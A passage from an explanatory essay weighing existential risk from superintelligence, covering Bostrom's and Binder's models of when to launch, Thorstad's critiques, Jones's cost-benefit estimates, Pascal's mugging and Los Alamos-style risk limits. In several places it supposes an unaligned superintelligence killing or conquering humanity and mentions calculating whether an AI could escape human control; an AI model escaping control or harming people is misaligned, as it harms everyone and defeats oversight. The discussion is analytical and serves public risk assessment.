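Discounting at 3% lowers the cutoffs in the last two rows to 15% and 9%. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects US life expectancy to rise by 16 years by 2100 if AI advances rapidly. People alive today would get only part of that gain. Given such forecasts, they have good reason to refuse a 50% risk, and often to spend years reducing a 20% risk.

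The advice to pause after reaching the capability is more robust, because safety work would still be most productive then. The advice to hurry beforehand depends on the size of the benefit. In the earlier example, the capability is ten years away and the risk starts at 20%. With 20 extra years at stake and no discounting, people should still reach the capability as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. With 10 extra years, they should take about nine of the ten years to reach it and then pause.

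Launching soon is also much less appealing if medicine can lengthen lives first. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. If people already had a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a launch that offered nothing more would have a cutoff of zero. If the launch also made life twice as good, the cutoff would be 50%.

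If medicine developed during a pause delivered only eight of the 20 extra years, close to the share the panel's forecasts imply for slow AI progress, the cutoff would still fall from 33% to 20% (1 − 48/60).

Bostrom doubts that such medicine would arrive quickly, because treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change in death rates near the arrival of superintelligence is more likely to be a rise than a fall, since less capable systems could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. Doubling the death rate only modestly shortens the best pauses in his tables. For a system that already exists and carries a 20% risk, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to about seven months.

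One reader objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of longer lives without superintelligence. That chance should be estimated too, because it determines how much existing people lose by waiting. Bostrom has agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile for them.

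## Counting future generations

Bostrom's timing model counts only the interests of people who are already alive. The impersonal view also counts later generations, who could far outnumber today's eight billion people. Including them changes both the comparison with nuclear war and the case for launching soon.

### The unborn in the nuclear debate

In the early 1980s, some people argued that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one that killed several hundred million. The astronomer Carl Sagan objected that this left out everyone who would never be born. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), he assumed a steady population of five billion, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, roughly how long a successful species lasts. That makes 500 trillion people still to come. By this measure, extinction is a million times worse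 than a war that kills 500 million. McMahan (1986) found that arguments about whether it was better to be "red or dead" also ignored later generations.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the second outcome means 7.92 billion deaths and the third adds 80 million. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to disagree. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, explains that Parfit was thinking mainly of moral philosophy, which extinction would end before it had answered its main questions. Coghlan adds the loss of art, science and the variety of human cultures, and none of these reasons requires counting unborn people.

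Parfit was right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a British sample about a similar choice in which the smaller disaster killed 80% of humanity. Among those who ranked extinction as the worst outcome and no disaster as the best, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no disaster and 80% dying. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a future better than today in every way. The prompts may have hinted at the expected answer, but the results suggest that many people overlook the long-term future rather than considering it and deciding that it doesn't matter.

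Counting future people changes the ranking of the two dangers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and nuclear weapons 0.074%. If extinction means losing Sagan's 500 trillion lives, the expected loss is 1.9 trillion lives from AI and 370 billion from nuclear war. Disasters with survivors add tens of millions of expected deaths, which hardly affect these totals but were enough to put nuclear war ahead in some of the earlier comparisons.

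The fivefold gap assumes that survivors always recover. If they never rebuilt after one catastrophe in ten, whatever its cause, the superforecasters' probabilities of catastrophe would put the chance of permanently losing humanity's prospects at 0.56% for AI and 0.47% for nuclear war. The long-term danger from nuclear war therefore depends mostly on whether civilisation could recover, which is one of the least certain parts of the forecast. Including disempowerment would raise the figure for AI.

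### Astronomical waste

Sagan's 500 trillion people all live on Earth. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each of its roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars could support ten billion people, it would have room for 10²³ people at once. Delaying the settlement of those stars by a century would then mean 10²³ fewer lives of a hundred years each, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second of delay.

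A second estimate allows for minds that run on computers. A star's energy might power 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. That would be enough for 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future is a billion years long, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion.

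The number of lives cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. The result depends on how long the future lasts. If it lasts ten million years, Sagan's figure, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 100,000 years of delay. If it lasts one million years, the same reduction is worth 10,000. Someone who completely rejects galactic settlement can therefore still conclude that safety matters far more than speed.

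The argument requires that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that extra lives don't lose value as their number grows. Bostrom says both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead treats the importance of preventing extinction as depending partly on whether extra lives do lose value. If a second million years of flourishing added little to the first, extinction would still be a terrible loss, but the huge number of possible future lives would no longer make that loss astronomically large.

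In 2003, Bostrom advised standard utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He also recognized then that people who count only existing lives would have to balance this danger against death from old age, so his later paper on timing doesn't contradict the earlier one. Most of the public would not go as far as his utilitarians. In surveys described in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, people in the United States and China considered preventing extinction a priority alongside health care, poverty and education. The median respondent said extinction would need to be roughly 30% likely before preventing it became the top priority.

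### When other dangers continue

Nuclear war, engineered plagues and other dangers could end humanity while superintelligence is delayed. Without them, the impersonal view would favor delay for as long as safety kept improving at any noticeable rate. Binder's 2021 model includes these dangers in calculating which launch date gives humanity the best chance of a good long-term future. In the model, an aligned superintelligence secures that future and ends the other dangers, while an unaligned one kills everyone.

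If b is the background existential risk each year and r is the rate at which AI risk falls, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches

p* = b/(b + r)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts AI risk by 5% of its current level each year, p* is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. At that point, another year of safety work would cut AI risk by 5% of 2%, or about 0.1 percentage points. The chance that something else ends humanity during that year is also 0.1%, so waiting no longer helps.

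The next table gives p* for other values.

| Background risk per year | AI risk falls by 1% a year | By 5% a year | By 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

If AI risk starts at 20%, the best wait in the middle case is about 46 years. Launching at once gives humanity an 80% chance of a good future. Waiting that long raises the chance to 94%, even after allowing for a 4.5% chance that another disaster comes first.

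Bostrom's formula for existing people has almost the same form as Binder's, but it uses an individual's yearly risk of death, 2.5%, instead of the yearly risk of extinction. If AI risk falls at the same rate as in Binder's calculation, the average person in Bostrom's should launch as soon as that risk is below 32%, which means immediately if it starts at 20%. So the 46-year difference comes almost entirely from whose survival is counted.

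A background risk of 0.1% a year is probably too high if it means extinction alone. It adds up to almost 10% a century, whereas the superforecasters' figure for extinction from nuclear weapons is equivalent to about 0.001% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six, but *High risk, low reward* notes that he assigns only one in 10,000 to natural causes and attributes much of the rest to AI and engineered plagues. Including AI risk in the background rate would count it twice. If the background risk is 0.01% a year, the best wait from a starting AI risk of 20% grows to about 90 years.

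Waiting forever is not the best choice in the model. A constant background risk of 0.1% a year would end humanity after 1,000 years on average. If a successful launch would secure a billion years, even a launch with a one-in-100,000 chance of success is better than never launching. This extreme result holds only if nobody can reduce the other dangers without superintelligence. Arms control and better defences against disease would lower b and make longer waits worthwhile.

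Other models can support faster AI development. The charity evaluator GiveWell described a simple calculation based on a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. In that calculation, faster AI progress could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme dangers, because the world would spend less time exposed to those that don't come from AI. The result depended heavily on quantities that are hard to estimate.

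Binder also points out that better safety techniques could backfire. A government that feared nuclear attack might act on a background risk of 1% a year and launch a superintelligence once the risk from it fell to 17%, though waiting until it fell to 2% would be best for humanity. If a published technique cut the risk from 20% to 15%, such a government might launch at once. That would leave humanity worse off if the government would otherwise have waited until a more careful developer was ready.

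### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is very high should value reducing it less, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to have a vast future anyway.

In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same existential risk, r. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is four if r is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises humanity's chance of completing this century, and then having four more on average, by 10 percentage points. That is worth 10% of five centuries, or half a century. Halving a 2% risk is worth 1% of 50 centuries, which is also half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century,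 because the next century carries the same risk.

This also weakens the argument for delay. If humanity can expect only 400 more years, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies four years of delay instead of ten million.

*High risk, low reward* also considers more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. If value doesn't grow, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about half the value of the present century.

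The way out is to assume that the danger is temporary. Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century until the dangerous period ends.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
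|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far or this fast. Nobody has explained how the danger would fall a hundredfold even if humanity grows wiser. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but new technology creates new dangers, and countries have an incentive to let others pay. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against a superintelligence that had already conquered Earth.

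He also leaves open the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which is the best reply for the present comparison. Humanity may have to go through the transition to superintelligence only once, and a system that reliably prevented wars, plagues and attacks by other AIs could keep later risk very low. Binder's model makes the strong assumption that this will happen. The protection would have to last for thousands of centuries without becoming a tyranny.

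A fall in risk need not be certain to matter, however. Suppose there is a 90% chance that risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it soon falls to 0.01%. The expected future is then about 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10,000, or roughly 1,000 centuries, so avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth 1,000 years of delay. Almost all of that average comes from the optimistic case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could hold. With that many people, a far smaller chance of the optimistic case would be enough to justify the delay, if such small chances should count at all.

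Thorstad's argument has little effect on how AI ranks against nuclear war, because a shorter future reduces the loss from extinction by the same proportion, whatever the cause. The argument matters more for weighing future generations against the cures and longer lives that people alive today might gain.

### Three corrections to the arithmetic

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad criticises how others calculate the stakes. He first disputes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom multiplied that reduction by 10¹⁶ possible future lives on Earth, but humanity gets all those lives only if it survives for a billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million in every century,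 roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates for this century. The reduction that seems tiny therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk per century. This objection is strong for dangers that recur, but weaker if superintelligence is a one-time danger and humanity is safe once it has passed.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk. One study estimated that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved, on the most favourable of its three models. Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% a century, which raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the danger only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. Estimates of the value of AI safety work need the same correction, because they are too high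 if they assume humanity will be safe from everything else.

The third mistake is to confuse how many people could live with how many probably will. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries. If they settle worldwide at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with the 50 million billion in one of MacAskill's estimates. Extinction today would then mean the loss of up to 38 billion lives, including the eight billion people now alive. That is almost five times the immediate death toll, which is far less than a million times.

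The problem remains even if humanity settles space. One model assumes humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Extinction risk then has to be below about 1.3% a century for money spent on preventing extinction to do more good than money spent on global health. Thorstad instead assumes settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

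The birth projections extend today's habits over many centuries, though, and they are least reliable for a future with superintelligence, which could end ageing or make raising children much easier. Thorstad also notes that digital minds designed to value expansion could multiply far more readily than people.

### Whether unborn people have a claim

A defender of the person-affecting view can accept the large estimates of how many people could live in the future and answer that these numbers don't matter. On this view, the victims of extinction are the people the disaster kills. People who would have been born later have no complaint, because they never exist to miss out on a life.

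Many people seem to see some value in adding happy people to the world. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

One difficulty for this view, which Bostrom points out, is that almost any large decision changes who is born, because it changes when people meet and which sperm fertilises which egg. So if a government buried nuclear waste carelessly and poisoned a city 300 years later, most of the victims would not have existed under a more careful policy. On the strictest person-affecting view, the policy did not make them worse off as long as their lives were still worth living. Most people would still say the policy was wrong, which suggests that future people count for something even when their identities depend on what we do.

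Duties to people who will exist anyway don't imply a duty to ensure that people exist. Someone could care about the poisoned city and still be indifferent to a world without people. But such a person may have other reasons to dread extinction, such as Coghlan's concern for art and science or Sagan's thought that extinction would undo what our ancestors worked for.

A compromise is to give possible people some weight, but less than living ones. The result still depends on which population estimate one believes. If each possible person counts for one ten-thousandth of a living person, Sagan's 500 trillion are equivalent to 50 billion living people, more than six times the present population. If there will be only 30 billion future births, they are equivalent to three million living people, and the interests of those alive today outweigh theirs.

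### Futures that are bad, or worse than extinction

All of these sums assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, since most people think that current lives are, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could presumably provide decent conditions. But factory farming shows that a powerful civilisation can still be cruel, and a large future could contain a great deal of suffering among animals or digital minds.

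If most surviving futures fall far short of the best, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, preventing extinction is worth less and improving the future matters more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing exclusively on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures fall into two sharply separated groups.

After a nuclear extinction, nobody would carry on human civilisation, whereas an unaligned superintelligence might leave behind a population of digital minds. If these minds were conscious and had good lives, a strict impersonal view would count their happiness against the loss. But nobody knows whether they would be conscious, and an AI indifferent to human welfare would have no obvious reason to give them good lives, so this possibility is a weak basis for accepting the risk.

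Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. Coghlan describes a utilitarian ranking in which the worst calamity is for conscious beings to suffer without enough enjoyment to make up for it, followed by the end of all conscious life. Binder's model leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. To include them, suppose a launch has an 80% chance of a good future, worth 100, a 19% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1% chance of lasting suffering, worth −100. Its expected value is 80 − 1 = 79. If lasting suffering is worth −1,000, the expected value falls to 70. At −10,000 it is −20, so a 1% chance of lasting suffering outweighs an 80% chance of a good future.

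How bad we judge lasting suffering to be can reverse a decision about safety. Suppose a training method makes an AI more likely to keep people alive but less reliable about how it treats them. It lowers the chance of extinction from 19% to 14% and raises the chance of lasting suffering from 1% to 2%, so the chance of a good future rises from 80% to 84%. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a good future is worth 100, the method raises the expected value from 79 to 82 if lasting suffering is worth −100, but lowers it from 70 to 64 if lasting suffering is worth −1,000. The method is worth using only if lasting suffering is less than four times as bad as a good future is good.

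## Deciding whether an uncertain danger deserves attention

A government can study a danger without stopping the technology that might cause it. Attention means researching how a superintelligence could go wrong, monitoring the systems that companies are building, and preparing for accidents. Halting the technology is a much bigger step, because that would delay or prevent any benefits to people.

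Funding research or halting development is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of damage. A $10 billion research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile if the catastrophe's probability were above 0.01%. A halt that cost $5 trillion and removed half of the risk would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 1%. On these invented figures, someone who puts the probability at 0.1% should support the research and oppose the halt. Research may also change the probability estimate, and it is much easier to stop a research programme than to make up for years of lost progress.

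### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the usual American value of a life, $10 million, to spending on AI safety. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this comes to 5–10% of income a year. Removing the whole risk would justify spending that much, and removing half of it would justify half as much. The calculation counts only people alive today.

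Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of its output. By the same proportion, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's output, or 1.3% a year for a decade. Jones warns that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. People could also see Covid killing their neighbours and knew that staying at home helped, whereas both the danger from superintelligence and the remedies are disputed.

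In Jones's model, society spends a share of its income on safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The table shows how the best level of spending changes with these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of output each year | Risk that remains |
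|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year, which is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

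These shares look too high by Jones's own arithmetic. In the baseline, ten years of spending would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. Jones seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety gained from ten. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the first dollar in the baseline would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. Spending would become worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.4%, or if money were about 2.4 times as effective.

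The value of a life still gives a useful test for any particular programme. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. A $34 billion programme would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.001 percentage points. To be worthwhile, spending 1% of output for a decade would have to cut a 1% risk to about 0.91%. Nobody has measured how much each dollar would reduce the risk, but the case for the first few billion dollars is much stronger than the case for hundreds of billions, because the first few billion could go to the most promising projects.

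Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. In their view, a democratic government can't base its policy on the interests of future generations alone, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

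If the stakes are high enough, even a tiny probability can dominate an expected-value calculation. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a few symbols can describe a number too long to write out, so the number of supposed victims can grow much faster than the threat loses credibility. Yudkowsky would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say exactly which step of the reasoning was wrong.

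Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who forgot his gun uses a similar argument on Pascal, but with finite numbers. He offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for Pascal's wallet, whose contents Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

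Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism or recklessness. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed benefit. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that will almost certainly fail but might allow an endless number of blissful lives in the far future. A fanatic funds the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

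Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
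| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems reasonable, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unpleasant implications. A reckless theory implies that we should accept every trade. A timid theory implies that we should sometimes turn down an enormous improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third kind of theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

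The usual way to be timid is to cap how valuable an outcome can be. But then the number of happy people who lived in ancient Egypt could affect which charity is best today, because it affects how close the world already is to the cap. Wilkinson finds this harder to believe than fanaticism. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues instead, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, just as they made decisions without it for most of history.

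Nobody has settled this dispute, and it matters for AI mainly when the case for action depends on astronomical numbers of future people. Such a case gives little guidance, because it can be made equally well for AI research and for trivial acts. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future to argue that Pascal should buy him a pint, since everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting that future.

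### Ordinary risks and small contributions

Most people who worry about AI don't think the probability is tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people reason about 1% chances all the time, and gives the example that about 1% of people have red hair. The writer's guess for human extinction in the next decade is about 1%, far below the 10–50% that many AI safety workers gave when asked. But even 1% is extraordinarily high for a technology. Engineers working on malaria vaccines or better batteries would put the chance that their work kills everyone at practically zero.

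*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) suggests that a risk of at least one in a million should count as ordinary. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still carry a second engine, and pilots practise for a failure most will never see. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of a collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, are thousands of times higher than Lewis's threshold. Even if those forecasts are a hundred times too high, the actual risk is still well above it.

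However, a high risk doesn't mean that anyone can reduce it, and what matters is the chance that your action makes the difference. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* illustrates this with a story in which God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

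For one person, that chance may be small. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each person lowers it by one in a million, or 8,000 expected lives saved. If together they lower it by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the average is one in a billion, or eight lives. Efforts can also backfire, as in Binder's example of a published safety technique that prompts an early launch. If each contribution were 55% likely to help and 45% likely to do equal harm, the average benefit would fall to a tenth of these figures.

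It would be a mistake to dismiss a contribution of one in a billion just because it is well below Lewis's threshold. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking adds about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury, but doing so once a day for 70 years adds up to roughly an 18% chance. In the same way, 10,000 contributions of one in a billion lower the risk by one in 100,000, which would justify a $34 billion programme on the earlier figures. It therefore makes more sense to judge the whole effort first and then ask whether one more person is worth the cost. This problem is much smaller for the US government, which can regulate the leading companies directly.

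### Precaution and the value of waiting

The precautionary argument is that people should act against a serious and irreversible harm before they are certain of it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares AI with climate change and the hole in the ozone layer, where companies used scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It concludes that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction justifies heavy regulation. The comparison supports early preparation, but scientists studying those two problems could measure the atmosphere, and nobody can yet measure a superintelligence. Refusing to build superintelligence can also do irreversible harm, as in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, so precaution alone can't settle the matter.

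Economists call the benefit of waiting "option value", meaning what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a planned system has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous, and launching it is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it is dangerous. Launching immediately is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. If research would identify a dangerous system in time to cancel the launch, and the research and delay together reduce the value by 5, the average rises to 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85.

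If the research would catch only half of all dangerous systems, waiting is worth 60, which is still better than launching immediately. If it would catch none, waiting is worth 35 and the delay is a waste. The argument depends on learning something during the wait and being able to act on it. A government that doesn't know which data centres train the most advanced models may discover a danger and still have no way to stop it.

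Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible. He also cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might shorten the time of perils and leave humanity rich enough to spend more on safety. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to value information, but it isn't always a reason to go slowly.

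### How much risk society accepts elsewhere

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and colleagues showed that such a reaction would not sustain itself. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, their argument was convincing but gave no probability, and they recommended further work in case the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on the end of the world just before the test.

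The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large" an estimate of the danger. It was also a fairly permissive limit, since a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive today equals 24,000 expected deaths.

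Other limits are much stricter. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calculates that, to match official policy on radiation, a physics experiment's yearly risk of destroying the world would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵, even if future generations are given no weight. Such a limit might suit an experiment done out of curiosity, but it would be much harder to defend for a technology that might cure cancer.

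Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But the passengers might accept if one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge. The acceptable risk depends on what people gain by taking it and on whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit.

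In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to follow the Los Alamos example and calculate the danger of a superintelligence before releasing it. Tegmark himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he made the proposal in a paper with three of his students, and that the calculation would cover whether the AI could escape human control.

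The Los Alamos scientists could calculate how much energy known reactions would release and lose. No comparable theory exists for superintelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor object. Even calculations based on good physics can be wrong. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 4 to 8. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that the bomb's designers had left out reactions involving one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

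The chance that a calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed. If flawed reasoning would mean a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the company's figure.

Tegmark's proposal would still be useful if it made companies publish their assumptions. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk well in advance and involving experts with no stake in the project. Both would matter a great deal for AI, because a company that has already spent billions on a system has a strong reason to find its risk acceptable. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is more than a thousand times Compton's limit, so adopting that limit would rule out superintelligence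 until the estimates were far lower. Some people would welcome such a halt, but deciding on one would require comparing the risk with the benefits.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as an example of how critics try to push the subject aside. The editorial's concern is reasonable, since public attention is limited and AI companies may prefer a debate about future machines to one about bias or fraud in their current products.

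*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on how such narratives affect public opinion, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

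The stories about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than an existential disaster. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger third experiment found no such effect.

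This is good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make people forget about present harms. But an online survey in which people read for a few minutes can't show how months of such coverage would affect a parliament's timetable or a charity's budget, where time or money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends spending most effort on more urgent AI risks while preparing for the existential ones. This recommendation relies partly on the view that companies are "not very close" to building a threatening system, a view that rapid progress has since made harder to defend. Some measures, such as independent testing and accident reporting, would help with both kinds of harm.

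Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to hold attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

Even so, the danger was no longer a fringe subject by December 2026. Discussion of it had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. In July 2026, the signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" development, according to Democracy Now! Polls that year found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In September, Axios described warnings of extinction as "breaking into the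 mainstream" after researchers at Anthropic spoke out.

Concern about the danger does not easily lead AI companies to slow down. Jones told Gilson that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the others to race whatever it does, so it races too. He suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

### High stakes on both sides

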